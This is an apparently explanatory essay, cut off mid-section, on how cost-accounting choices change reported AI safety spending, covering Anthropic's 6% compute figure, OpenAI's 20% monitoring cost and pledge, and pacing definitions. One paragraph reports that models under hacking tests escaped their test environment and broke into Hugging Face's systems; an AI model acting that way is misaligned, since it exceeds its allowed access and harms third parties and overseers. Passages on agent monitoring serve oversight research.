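# Allocating shared costs when measuring an AI developer's safety spending

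## Cost accounting terms and what an AI developer spends money on

Cost accounting is the branch of accounting used to work out what a particular product, department or contract costs. It developed in factories, where a manager can easily work out the timber and wages that went into a table but has no obvious way to decide how much of the rent or the foreman's salary to assign to it. AI developers, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI that train large AI models and sell access to them, have the same problem when they try to state what they spend on safety. Safety work aims to keep models from causing harm, for example by testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or studying why models sometimes deceive their users. The people who do it draw salaries and run experiments on expensive chips, but they also share offices, software and security staff with the rest of the company.

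Because of those shared costs, two developers can do the same safety work and publish different figures. Suppose each spends $10 billion a year, half of it on research. Each pays its safety researchers $200 million and can show from its logs that their experiments used $300 million of computing. Each also has $2 billion of costs shared across the whole company. The first developer counts only the salaries and the logged computing, divides by all spending, and reports a safety share (safety cost divided by a stated total) of 5%. The second also counts a tenth of the shared costs, because safety researchers make up a tenth of its staff, then divides by research spending and reports 14%.

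### Kinds of cost

A cost object is anything whose cost someone wants to know, from a company's whole safety programme to one test of one model. The company has to choose the cost object first, because a cost is direct or indirect only in relation to one. A direct cost is one that the company can use its records to tie to a single cost object, such as the salary of a researcher who works only on safety, or the fee of an outside firm that attacks a model to find its weak points. An indirect cost, or overhead, supports several cost objects, and no record ties it to any one of them. For example, the salaries of the team that guards the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft are an overhead of both safety research and product engineering. If the cost object were "security", the same salaries would be a direct cost.

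Whether a cost is fixed or variable is a separate question. A fixed cost stays the same over a period however much the company does, and a variable cost rises with activity. Computing can be either. Anthropic filed a prospectus for its first public sale of shares in October 2026, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted seven computing contracts in it worth $630 billion. About 70% of that sum is non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay it whether or not it uses the capacity. Chips rented at short notice are closer to a variable cost. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quoted the company's statement that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year commitments. An extra safety experiment therefore adds its full price to the company's bill if it runs on chips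 rented that week, but almost nothing if it runs on chips already under contract, though it may then delay other work.

To divide overheads, accountants gather the ones that they mean to divide in the same way into a cost pool. They then choose an allocation base, the quantity that decides how much of the pool each cost object bears:

charge to a cost object = cost pool × (the cost object's amount of the base ÷ the total amount of the base)

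A developer might have a cost pool of $60 million for its security team. With headcount as the base, if 300 of its 3,000 employees work on safety, safety's share is $6 million. With chip-hours as the base (one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour), if safety experiments use 4% of them, safety's share is $2.4 million. Both bases are defensible because security staff protect the clusters as well as people's accounts and laptops.

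A joint cost is the cost of one activity that yields two results at once. A refinery gets petrol and diesel from the same barrel of crude, and no meter could show how much of the barrel's price belongs to the petrol. In AI development, a joint cost can come from a training method such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. One training run can make the model more useful to customers and also less willing to explain how to build a weapon, and no log could show how much of the run's cost belongs to each result. The cost of a shared cluster is easier to divide, because safety jobs and capability jobs (which aim to make models more able, as opposed to safer) each use their own hours, and scheduling software can log those hours.

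### Three treatments, and why factories bother

An accountant can trace a cost, apportion it or leave it unallocated. Tracing assigns the cost based on a record of actual use, such as logged chip-hours. Apportioning splits it among cost objects using a chosen rule, as with the security team above. An unallocated cost appears in the report as a separate item and belongs to no cost object.

Sometimes it is best to leave a cost unallocated. Anthropic recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for its donation-matching programme in the third quarter of 2026, according to the company's account in Rijo's article. If safety researchers made up a tenth of the staff, allocating that charge by headcount would add $200 million to the quarter's safety costs, even though the charge funded no additional safety tests.

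Factories accept rough apportionments first because they need them to value stock. Accounting standards require a manufacturer to carry unsold goods at their full cost of production, including overheads. If a factory has $1 million of overheads, makes 10,000 tables and sells 8,000, it carries $200,000 of the overheads forward with the 2,000 unsold tables. It charges that amount against profit when those tables sell. Without a rule for spreading overheads, the factory could not state its profit for the year.

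Firms also allocate shared costs to set prices, which have to cover overheads. Where a customer has agreed to pay cost plus a margin, as governments often do for weapons, the allocation rule directly affects the bill. Managers also use full costs to judge products, which can lead to the well-known mistake of dropping a product that is worth making. The product may show a loss only because it is charged part of the rent, which the factory would owe anyway.

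A developer's safety work produces no inventory and has no price. The use of a safety spending figure is most like a company's use of cost figures to judge its products, except that the people judging are regulators, investors and researchers outside the company who want to compare developers. Shared costs can mislead in both cases. A developer would keep spending most of the head-office costs included in its safety figure even if it closed its safety teams.

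### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

Computing is the largest cost at both companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, dates from 26 October 2026. The company amended it a week later to add results through the end of September. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, gives revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion for those nine months, which imply operating costs of $34.5 billion. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $18.8 billion, or 55% of that. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the corresponding figures for the first half, taken from the original filing.

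The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, with close to half of the costs going to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. That is consistent with the $16.3 billion listed for OpenAI's cloud computing in 2025 in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. Epoch AI also used press reports to estimate Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research computing and $2.7 billion for inference, the running of finished models for customers.

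| Developer and period | Operating costs ($bn) | Computing ($bn) | Computing as part of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 34.0 | 16.3 | 48% |
| Anthropic, 2025 (estimate) | 9.7 | 6.8 | 70% |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | 17.0 | 8.9 | 53% |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | 17.5 | 9.9 | 56% |

Staff costs are much harder to estimate. Epoch AI could not separate them from Anthropic's other expenses for 2025, and outsiders can make only a partial calculation for 2026. Anthropic's costs other than computing were about $7.7 billion in the third quarter. The company also publishes an adjusted operating margin, 15% for that quarter, which according to Sacra leaves out share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. The adjusted result is about $3.1 billion better than the reported loss. Donation matching accounts for $2.0 billion of that difference, and most of the remaining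 $1.1 billion or so is presumably share-based pay. Subtracting the $3.1 billion from the $7.7 billion leaves about $4.6 billion for cash salaries, marketing, legal costs, payments to cloud partners and everything else. The share that went to salaries can't be determined from these figures.

The figures in the table are also not quite comparable. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models on their own cloud services, and Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic books all the revenue from these sales and pays for the computing behind them. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the computing. This accounting difference may change estimates of a developer's computing by around 10 to 25%. Two companies with identical safety teams would therefore show different safety shares of total spending if only one paid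 for the computing behind its resellers' sales.

Growth also distorts the share. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025, and a safety programme had to use more than four times as much computing a year later to keep its proportion. Much of the growth probably came from serving customers, since revenue rose thirteenfold over the same period. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculated that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Growth in serving customers would affect safety's share of research computing much less than its share of all spending.

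Research computing includes much more than the final training runs that produce named models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion research computing budget in 2024. Using spending figures from two Chinese developers' share-sale documents, they found that the runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million budget between the last quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million budget between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025.

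The totals for the Chinese companies come from their own documents, but the cost of the final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu started from the number of arithmetic operations that went into each released model and converted it to money:

cost = operations ÷ (the chip's peak operations per second × the fraction of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They ran a simulation assuming that most training achieves 15 to 35% of peak chip performance and that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00. The uncertainty is large. One family of video models, Hailuo, accounts for much of MiniMax's figure, and without it the proportion falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. Z.ai's total covers only the fees it paid to outside computing suppliers, not the hardware it owns. Even so, all three percentages are well below half.

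The rest of the budget goes to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that the company never releases. Each experiment is a separate job with its own chip-hours, so a developer can trace the cost of safety experiments if someone recorded what each one was for. The safety share of final runs is harder to measure because Denain and Wu count post-training as part of them, and joint costs arise there in methods like learning from human feedback.

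### Where safety work falls in company accounts

American companies usually group costs in their published accounts by function, rather than by purposes such as safety. The usual lines are cost of revenue (what it costs to deliver what customers bought), research and development, sales and marketing, and general and administrative costs. Safety work falls under most of them. Researchers who study deception in models are a research and development cost. Software that screens customers' requests for dangerous content runs whenever a customer uses the model, so its computing is a cost of revenue. Lawyers who review a safety policy are an administrative cost. Adding up a developer's safety spending therefore requires separating out the safety portion of each line, and the published totals don't show how large those portions are.

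Anthropic's filing fits this description only in part. Its largest cost line, $18.8 billion for compute and infrastructure, groups spending by what the company bought, not by the function it served. The line covers training runs, safety experiments and customers' requests. As Sacra points out, it includes spending beyond serving customers, so it does not establish a gross margin (revenue less the cost of delivering the service). OpenAI's accounts have a cost of revenue line, about 81% of which went to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors. The computing for a filter on customers' requests would therefore fall under cost of revenue at OpenAI and under compute and infrastructure at Anthropic, where a reader cannot separate it even from the cost of training the next model.

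## What developers have disclosed about safety spending

Company accounts do not list safety spending separately, so the public figures come from blog posts, announcements and press reports. Most of these figures measure computing or staff, and none is a yearly safety budget in dollars.

### Anthropic's 6% of research computing

The most detailed figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a blog post of 17 September 2026. The post covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision), and how it divides its computing. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company chose to measure computing partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs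 to the AI R&D process".

Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research and development computing for safety research between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The total excludes computing used to serve customers. Anthropic measured the share itself, and IT之家 does not say whether the company counted chip-hours, arithmetic operations or money, or how it treated idle chips.

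The article defines Anthropic's safety research mainly by what the company left out. Anthropic did not count work that makes models both more capable and safer, or the computing for safety classifiers, which filter customers' requests. It calls the 6% figure conservative because of these two exclusions.

Both exclusions could change the share substantially. Suppose that another 10% of research computing went to work that served both aims. Counting all of it as safety would raise the share from 6% to 16%, and counting half would raise it to 11%. The computing used for classifiers seems to lie outside the research total, so including it would increase both the safety figure and the total. If classifiers used 5 chip-hours for every 100 that went to research, the share would be 11 out of 105, or about 10.5%.

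Anthropic also gave a second percentage. Safety took about 12% of the computing when the company counted only the AI research that AI carried out. If that work is part of the same total, the two percentages together say something about the rest. Call the AI-run portion of research computing *f*. Then:

safety share of the remaining research = (6% − 12% × *f*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

If AI ran a fifth of the research, measured by computing, safety would account for 4.5% of the rest, and the AI-run fifth would contain 40% of all safety computing. The AI-run portion could not be much above half, because its safety work alone would then exceed the 6%. The gap may be partly because big training runs, which use a lot of computing and mostly serve capability, fall outside the AI-run portion.

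A single week is also a short sample, because training comes in bursts. Suppose final training runs take about a tenth of a developer's research computing in a year, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI. If the developer had a steady supply of chips and packed those runs into ten weeks, they would occupy about half of its research chips during those weeks. If everything else shrank in proportion, a safety share of 6% would drop to about 3% and then recover, with no change in policy. IT之家 does not report what Anthropic was training in the middle of July.

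Anthropic's computing cost about $760 million a week from July to September. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 imply that research took about 60% of the company's computing that year, and the proportion has probably fallen since, as sales have grown quickly. If research took between 30% and 60%, and safety research used chips of average price, then 6% of research computing would cost roughly $14 million to $27 million a week. That would be 1 to 2% of the company's operating costs, before adding salaries.

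Anthropic warns against reading the 6% as a measure of effort. Safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model, IT之家 reported, so a developer with a large safety staff may still use a low share of its computing on safety. For example, a researcher who spends a month reading a model's answers earns a month's salary and uses very little chip time. But the share would also be low if a company's safety researchers wanted more chips and could not get them.

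The blog post also describes safety work that may or may not be included in the 6%. One monitoring system checks the actions of Anthropic's agents before they take effect. In August 2026 it covered more than a billion decisions and blocked about 0.002% of them. Another system reviews what agents have already done, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and passes the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers. An accountant could classify the computing used for this monitoring as safety research, a separate safety cost or a normal cost of running agents. IT之家's account does not say which of these Anthropic chose.

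Anthropic describes its measurements as prototypes, and developers still lack a common method and independent checks for comparing their figures. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems so they can monitor such figures. Two later papers go further. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes regular reports of computing use that auditors would verify, and *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) drafts a standard definition of capability work.

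### Money and staff at Anthropic

A company must disclose much more about its finances in an S-1, the filing for a public share sale, than in a blog post, so the S-1 is an obvious place to look for a safety budget. Anthropic describes itself in its S-1 as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Delaware law doesn't require such a company to spend a minimum amount on that duty.

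In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing with safety in mind and drew ten main lessons, none of which includes a safety budget. He thinks Anthropic is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" to sound like a normal company. Companies write prospectuses to attract investors, so even if he is right that the filing downplays safety costs, that does not show the costs are small.

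Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) instead assesses the company's progress towards its charter. Its first two chapters, titled "The technical problems of AI safety are solved" and "AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law", concern safety. These are goals for the world, and progress towards them doesn't necessarily reflect what Anthropic spends. The numbers in the foreword by Daniela Amodei, the company's president, are also counts of results, from which readers can't calculate spending. For example, she writes that people defending software used Claude, Anthropic's model, to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws.

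Anthropic gives only a rough figure for staff, writing that hundreds of its people work to safeguard against the risks of AI, among which it lists surveillance, cyberattacks and misinformation. "Hundreds" could mean 200 or 900, which in a company of 5,000 people would be anything from 4% to 18% of the staff. The meaning of the count also depends on whether it includes people who guard the company's own systems, or who spend one day a week on safety.

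A dollar figure is available for one project, a demonstration Anthropic published in April 2026. Nine AI agents worked in parallel on an open-ended safety research problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts the cost at roughly $18,000 of computing for more than 800 hours of agents' work, or about $22 an hour. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap in the task, while two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week.

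The $18,000 is a direct cost with a clear cost object, but it covers only computing, not the wages of the people who designed the problem and checked the results. The demonstration also points to a problem with any figure based on computing. Most of the cost of safety research is salaries when people do it and computing when agents do. A developer that hands safety research to agents may therefore report a rising safety share of computing while doing no more safety research than before.

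### Two OpenAI figures of 20%

OpenAI has twice cited a figure of 20% in connection with safety, three years apart, but the two percentages are unrelated.

*OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the addition. The company introduced the system after two events in 2026. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety rules.

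The 20% is therefore not a share of OpenAI's computing. It is an addition to the cost of the monitored work, and its effect on the company depends on how much work the system covers. If the monitored work makes up a fraction *c* of computing before the addition, then:

monitoring as a share of all computing = 0.2 × *c* ÷ (1 + 0.2 × *c*)

The share is about 2% if a tenth of computing is monitored, about 9% if half is, and nearly 17% if all of it is. Constantin's article does not give the fraction monitored, so an outsider can't tell which figure is closest. It also doesn't mention the staff who built the system or those who investigate its alarms.

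The 20% figure leaves out other precautions OpenAI took at the same time. It stopped reinforcement-learning training (training by trial and error, with rewards for good results) on its newest models for two weeks, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. These decisions mostly caused delay, which company accounts do not record. Much of the computing capacity was probably under contract anyway, and OpenAI used some of it for smaller training jobs and for tests of its safeguards. Those tests would count as safety work under most definitions. It is harder to say whether the delay itself was a safety cost, and a company that wanted a high figure could assign it a very large dollar value.

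In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team for "superalignment", research on how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised to dedicate 20% of the computing it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing it had secured by July 2023, but did not specify how it would spread that amount over four years. A developer that had secured 100,000 chips by then could keep such a promise by giving the team 20,000 chips for all four years. It could also argue that it owed the team only a fifth of one year's capacity in total, which would be 5,000 chips at a time if spread evenly, and that most of it could come in the last year. Either amount would become a smaller share of the developer's computing as the developer grew. If it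 doubled its chips every year, it would have 800,000 by July 2026, and the team's share would be 2.5% with 20,000 chips or about 0.6% with 5,000.

By most accounts the team did not get what OpenAI had promised. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. The same month, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that the team's computing never came close to the promised 20%, citing half a dozen people who knew its work. They said the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. The sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances, but their account fits with Leike's.

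Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the promise in August 2024 as a commitment to give at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. This version covers all safety work, not just research on controlling superhuman systems, so OpenAI could meet it by counting filters and routine tests that it would have run anyway. It also drops the reference to computing secured by July 2023. If "computing resources" meant current capacity, OpenAI would be promising far more than before, but Altman's statement did not make clear whether it did. Without a published record of computing use, outsiders could not check either version.

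### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large American developers do not appear to have published the share of their spending or computing that goes to safety. Microsoft did report in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* of May 2024 that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, over half of them full-time. Microsoft's use of "responsible AI" includes fairness and privacy as well as safety, and the report did not convert the part-time staff into full-time equivalents, which a cost calculation would need.

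In November 2023, Meta said that it had invested more than $20 billion in safety and security since 2016 and had around 40,000 people working in the area. Most of this work concerns harmful posts, fake accounts and similar problems on Facebook and Instagram rather than AI safety. Comparing the sum with Anthropic's 6% would make Meta look like the world's largest funder of AI safety, only because the two companies use "safety" to mean different things.

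### Counting publications instead

When companies disclose nothing about safety spending, an outsider can count what they publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an analysis from 8 January 2026, does this for three developers. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's, going back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. It does not cover Meta, Microsoft or xAI.

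The author then used Gemini Flash 3, a Google language model, to estimate from each publication's title the probability that it was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded the safety probability to one or zero, so each publication counted as either safety or not. Finally, the author fitted a curve for each company that estimates, at each point in time, the chance that a new publication is about safety, with 90% confidence intervals.

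Anthropic's safety share fell clearly over the period, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. The author had not expected this, given Anthropic's reputation, and suggested that someone judging only by recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally. But the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, so any ranking is weak.

The samples are small. Anthropic's 86 posts come to about 17 a year, so reclassifying two of them would move a year's share by 12 percentage points. OpenAI averages about six a year, so reclassifying one would move its share by 17 points. Rounding adds to the problem because a title with a safety probability of 51% counts in full while one with 49% does not count, although the papers may differ very little.

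The companies' choices about what to publish, and where, probably affect the results more than sampling error does. Anthropic puts many of its safety papers only on a separate blog for alignment research (research on making models act as their developers intend). The count missed these papers, so it understates Anthropic's safety output. The decline in Anthropic's share may also come from growth in its other publications, as the author points out. If Anthropic published 10 safety posts out of 12 in one year and 10 out of 20 a few years later, its share would fall from 83% to 50% even though its safety output stayed the same. Google DeepMind also publishes a great deal on biology, weather and other sciences, which lowers its safety share compared with companies that work only on language models.

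All three are also biased by what developers choose to publish. For commercial reasons, developers withhold most of the research that makes their best models more capable, but they have less reason to withhold safety research. Counting publications therefore probably overstates safety's share of the work on those models, by an amount that only the companies know.

Even a perfect count would be a poor measure of cost, because a paper based on $18,000 of computing counts the same as one that took a large team a year. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* names this as its biggest fault. The companies' publishing standards also seem to differ, with OpenAI setting a higher bar for blog posts than Anthropic does. The count is most useful for tracking one company over time, provided that its publishing habits stay the same, and Anthropic's probably did not.

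### The figures side by side

The table sets out the figures that concern AI safety. Even the two OpenAI percentages, which look identical, differ in both numerator and denominator.

| Figure | Numerator | Denominator | Unit | Period | Source of the figure | Treatment of shared costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, about 6% | Safety research | All AI research and development | Computing | 13 to 20 July 2026 | Anthropic | Work serving both aims is not safety; classifiers left out |
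| Anthropic, about 12% | Safety research carried out by AI | All AI research carried out by AI | Computing | 13 to 20 July 2026 | Anthropic | Presumably as for the 6% |
| Anthropic, "hundreds" | People working against AI risks | None | People | 2026 | Anthropic | Mixed duties not explained |
| Anthropic, about $18,000 | One safety research project | None | Money | Published April 2026 | Anthropic | Computing only |
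| OpenAI, about 20% | Added cost of monitoring | Computing cost of the monitored work | Computing cost | From August 2026 | OpenAI | Not stated |
| OpenAI, 20% pledge | Computing promised for superalignment | Computing secured by July 2023 | Computing | Four years from July 2023 | OpenAI, as a promise | Not stated |
| Microsoft, more than 400 | People working on responsible AI | None | People | End of 2023 | Microsoft | Part-time staff count as whole people |
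| Publication count, trends only | Publications with titles rated as safety | All publications collected | Posts and papers | 2016 to 2025, with later starts for Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Outside author | Each publication is all safety or none |

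## Deciding which activities count as safety

Anthropic had to decide what counted as safety before it could measure the 6%. Safety is harder to define as a cost object than a table or a weapons contract because one piece of work can serve several purposes.

Suppose an engineer writes a set of hacking exercises and uses 1,000 chip-hours to test a new model on them. The scheduling software records the engineer's name, the chips and the hours. The run looks like safety work if the company wants to find out whether the model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, and like capability work if the training team can also see from the scores where the model is weak. Better logs could record who used the scores, but someone would still have to decide which uses make the run a safety cost.

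Two proposals for drawing this line appeared on 17 November 2026. Both come from people who want to "pace" AI development, or deliberately slow the creation of more capable models. A pacing rule might cap the share of computing that a company can spend on improving its models, so it needs a definition of capability work. Westover and Sheffield drafted one for use in laws or voluntary commitments. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) includes another in a plan to move computing away from capability research. Similarly, Anthropic presents its computing figures as a measure of "the resources that power the development of more capable models".

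These definitions were therefore made to measure capability work, and safety is only part of what remains. The remainder also includes answering customers' requests, idle chips, and product work such as designing a better phone app, so a company that reported all of it as safety would overstate its safety spending.

### Westover and Sheffield's classification

Westover and Sheffield want a definition under which a large cut in capability computing would slow AI progress substantially, even if companies change or relabel their work to escape the definition. They also want rules simple enough that reasonable experts would mostly agree where an activity belongs, even when they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

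They point out that a very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does as capability work, would meet all these requirements. They propose a more limited one because it lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety and leaves room for outside access to models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. Their classification therefore excludes several kinds of work from the capability total, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development".

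Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping one or both of those exclusions if the definition proves too hard to apply. Without the safety exclusion, a company's safety research would be counted in its capability total. That might be acceptable for a pacing rule, but nobody could then calculate a safety share from the results.

In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capability than miss real capability work. This makes sense for a cap. If a company hides capability work worth 5% of its computing, it breaks the cap without anyone noticing, whereas wrongly counting 5% of safety work as capability only makes the cap a little tighter. But any safety work wrongly counted as capability is missing from the safety figure. If a company uses 10% of its research computing for safety, a reported 5% is as inaccurate as a reported 15%, and this preference makes the 5%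 more likely.

Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little computing as negligible, so it matters little how their definition classifies them. This approach works for measuring computing but not spending. Ten people who write a company's rules on when to withhold a model use almost no computing, but at $500,000 each they cost $5 million a year. Anyone who uses the classification to measure spending has to add rules for staff.

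### Dean and Larsen's rule

Dean and Larsen count any computing that improves capabilities as capability computing, even if it also helps safety. Their main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to support any of these. AI and human reviewers would sort the logged jobs. Dean and Larsen concede that a crisp definition is hard to give, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as companies can't get large capability gains from computing that the rule leaves out of the capability total.

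This rule depends on what a job achieves, a test that Westover and Sheffield avoid. They say their definition is not a perfect measure of whether an activity will improve capabilities, because the boundaries are too fuzzy. Effects can also appear late. A safety team might study how a model stores facts, and six months later a colleague might use the result to make training cheaper. A reviewer who classified the job on the day it ran could only have guessed at this. A company that applied the rule literally would have to correct its old figures.

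Dean and Larsen also set the threshold for capability work at different levels. Their general definition refers to "any" positive effect on capabilities, but they describe non-capability research as having "minimal" capability effects, and they count running models internally as safety if it has no "significant" ones. A safety project that slightly improves capabilities is capability work under the first wording but could be safety work under the others.

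Safety research probably often has small benefits for capabilities. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a scenario in which companies spend 25% of their computing on safety research. The group assumes that this research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% directly on capability work. If that benefit were spread across all the safety projects, each would advance capabilities a little. The strictest reading of Dean and Larsen's rule would then class the whole 25% as capability, leaving a safety share of zero.

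Some algebra shows why the rule gives low figures. Divide a developer's research computing into work that helps only safety (*s*), work that helps only capability (*c*) and work that helps both (*m*), so that *s* + *m* + *c* = 100%. Then:

safety share if any capability benefit makes work capability = *s*

safety share if any safety benefit makes work safety = *s* + *m*

The two results differ by *m*, the mixed work. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability. If so, *m* is more than half of the total, and the choice of rule affects the result more than any change the developer could make to its unmixed work.

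Dean and Larsen give an invented example of what a company might publish:

| Use of computing | Share of all computing |
|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Non-capability research and development | 4% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Customer traffic that the company later uses for training | 2% |

Non-capability research accounts for 4 of the 68 research points, or 5.9%. That is close to Anthropic's 6%, which also leaves out mixed work and classifiers. If a quarter of the capability research (16 points) also made models safer, a company could count that work as safety, add the classifiers to both its safety figure and its total, and report 24 of 72 points, or 33%, from the same logs.

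The rule can also lower a developer's safety share when its safety research succeeds. If a method for detecting errors in a model's reasoning turns out to help engineers train better models, further work on it counts as capability spending, even though the researchers are doing the same work as before.

In the blog version of their scheme, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean write that they published quickly because the matter is urgent and that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

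### Six activities under three definitions

Companies tend to use "safety" more broadly than either proposal does. Anthropic's count of "hundreds" of people working against AI risks and Sam Altman's promise of computing power for safety efforts across all of OpenAI both suggest defining safety as any activity that a company carries out at least partly to prevent its models from causing harm. The table applies this broad definition and the two pacing rules to six activities. The entries for Westover and Sheffield are inferences from their general principles.

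| Activity | Westover and Sheffield | Dean and Larsen | Broad company-style definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research | Safety if it is narrow safety work; capability if in doubt | Non-capability research if its capability effects are minimal; otherwise capability | Safety |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Safety if it is narrow safety work; capability if in doubt | Safety, unless the results also help to improve the model | Safety |
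| Training a model to refuse harmful requests | Probably capability if part of a general training run | Capability if part of a general training run; non-capability if run separately with minimal capability effects | Safety, for some or all of the run |
| Misuse classifiers on customer traffic | Probably not capability | A category of its own, outside research | Safety |
| Monitoring of internal agents | Depends on whether it counts as narrow safety work | Could be safety or support for capability research | Safety |
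| Protection of model weights | Negligible, because it needs little computing | Mostly invisible, because the unit is chip-hours | Safety |

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Researchers might use it to find out whether a model is hiding something or why it keeps getting a kind of arithmetic wrong. The same techniques serve both aims, so a reviewer would have to classify each project separately. A company that classified its whole interpretability team at once would count either all of the team's work as safety or none of it.

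Tests for dangerous capabilities raise the same problem as the hacking exercises above. Dean and Larsen put evaluations under internal inference, which they divide into capability and safety. A test of whether a model can help make a virus more infectious would normally count as safety. A test of whether a model can find flaws in software is harder to classify because customers pay for that ability.

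Whether refusal training counts as safety can depend on how a company organises its training runs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless. If all of this training happens in one run, the whole run counts as capability work under Dean and Larsen's rule, including the part that teaches the model to refuse. If the company moves the refusal training into a separate run at the end, that run could count as non-capability research. The safety share would then be higher, even though the final model might behave in almost the same way.

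Misuse classifiers cause less disagreement, since hardly anyone would call a filter on customers' requests capability work, but it is harder to decide which category they belong in. Dean and Larsen list them separately from research, so in their example the safety share of all computing is 4% without classifiers and 8% with them. Training a classifier, as opposed to running it, would presumably count as non-capability research.

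Monitoring of a company's own agents is the least settled of the six. Dean and Larsen would have companies log monitoring as a separate type of job linked to the work being watched, so its chip-hours should be easy to trace. But their published categories mention only monitors that check for misuse. When the agents are doing capability research, a company could count the monitor as a safety measure or as part of the cost of running agents, and the monitor may also improve the research by catching ordinary mistakes. If a developer monitored all its research at the same relative cost as OpenAI's system, it could report about a sixth of the combined computing for research and monitoring as either safety or capability.

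Both proposals give little guidance on how to count the cost of protecting model weights, because that cost is mainly salaries, locked-down hardware and secure buildings. A good reason to call this protection safety is that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and use it for attacks. But the weights are also among the company's most valuable assets, and it would guard them even if they were harmless. The broad definition still counts the whole cost, because preventing harm only has to be part of the reason. Including it hardly affects safety's share of computing but could greatly change its share of spending.

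### Arguments for a narrow and a broad definition

The main argument for a narrow definition is that companies would find it harder to inflate their safety shares. Once regulators or investors compare these shares, a developer gains from describing its projects as safety work, and most projects have some safety benefit it could cite. In Dean and Larsen's example, relabelling a tenth of the capability research would raise non-capability research from 4% of computing to 10.4%. A rule that disqualifies any work with a capability benefit would make such relabelling much harder.

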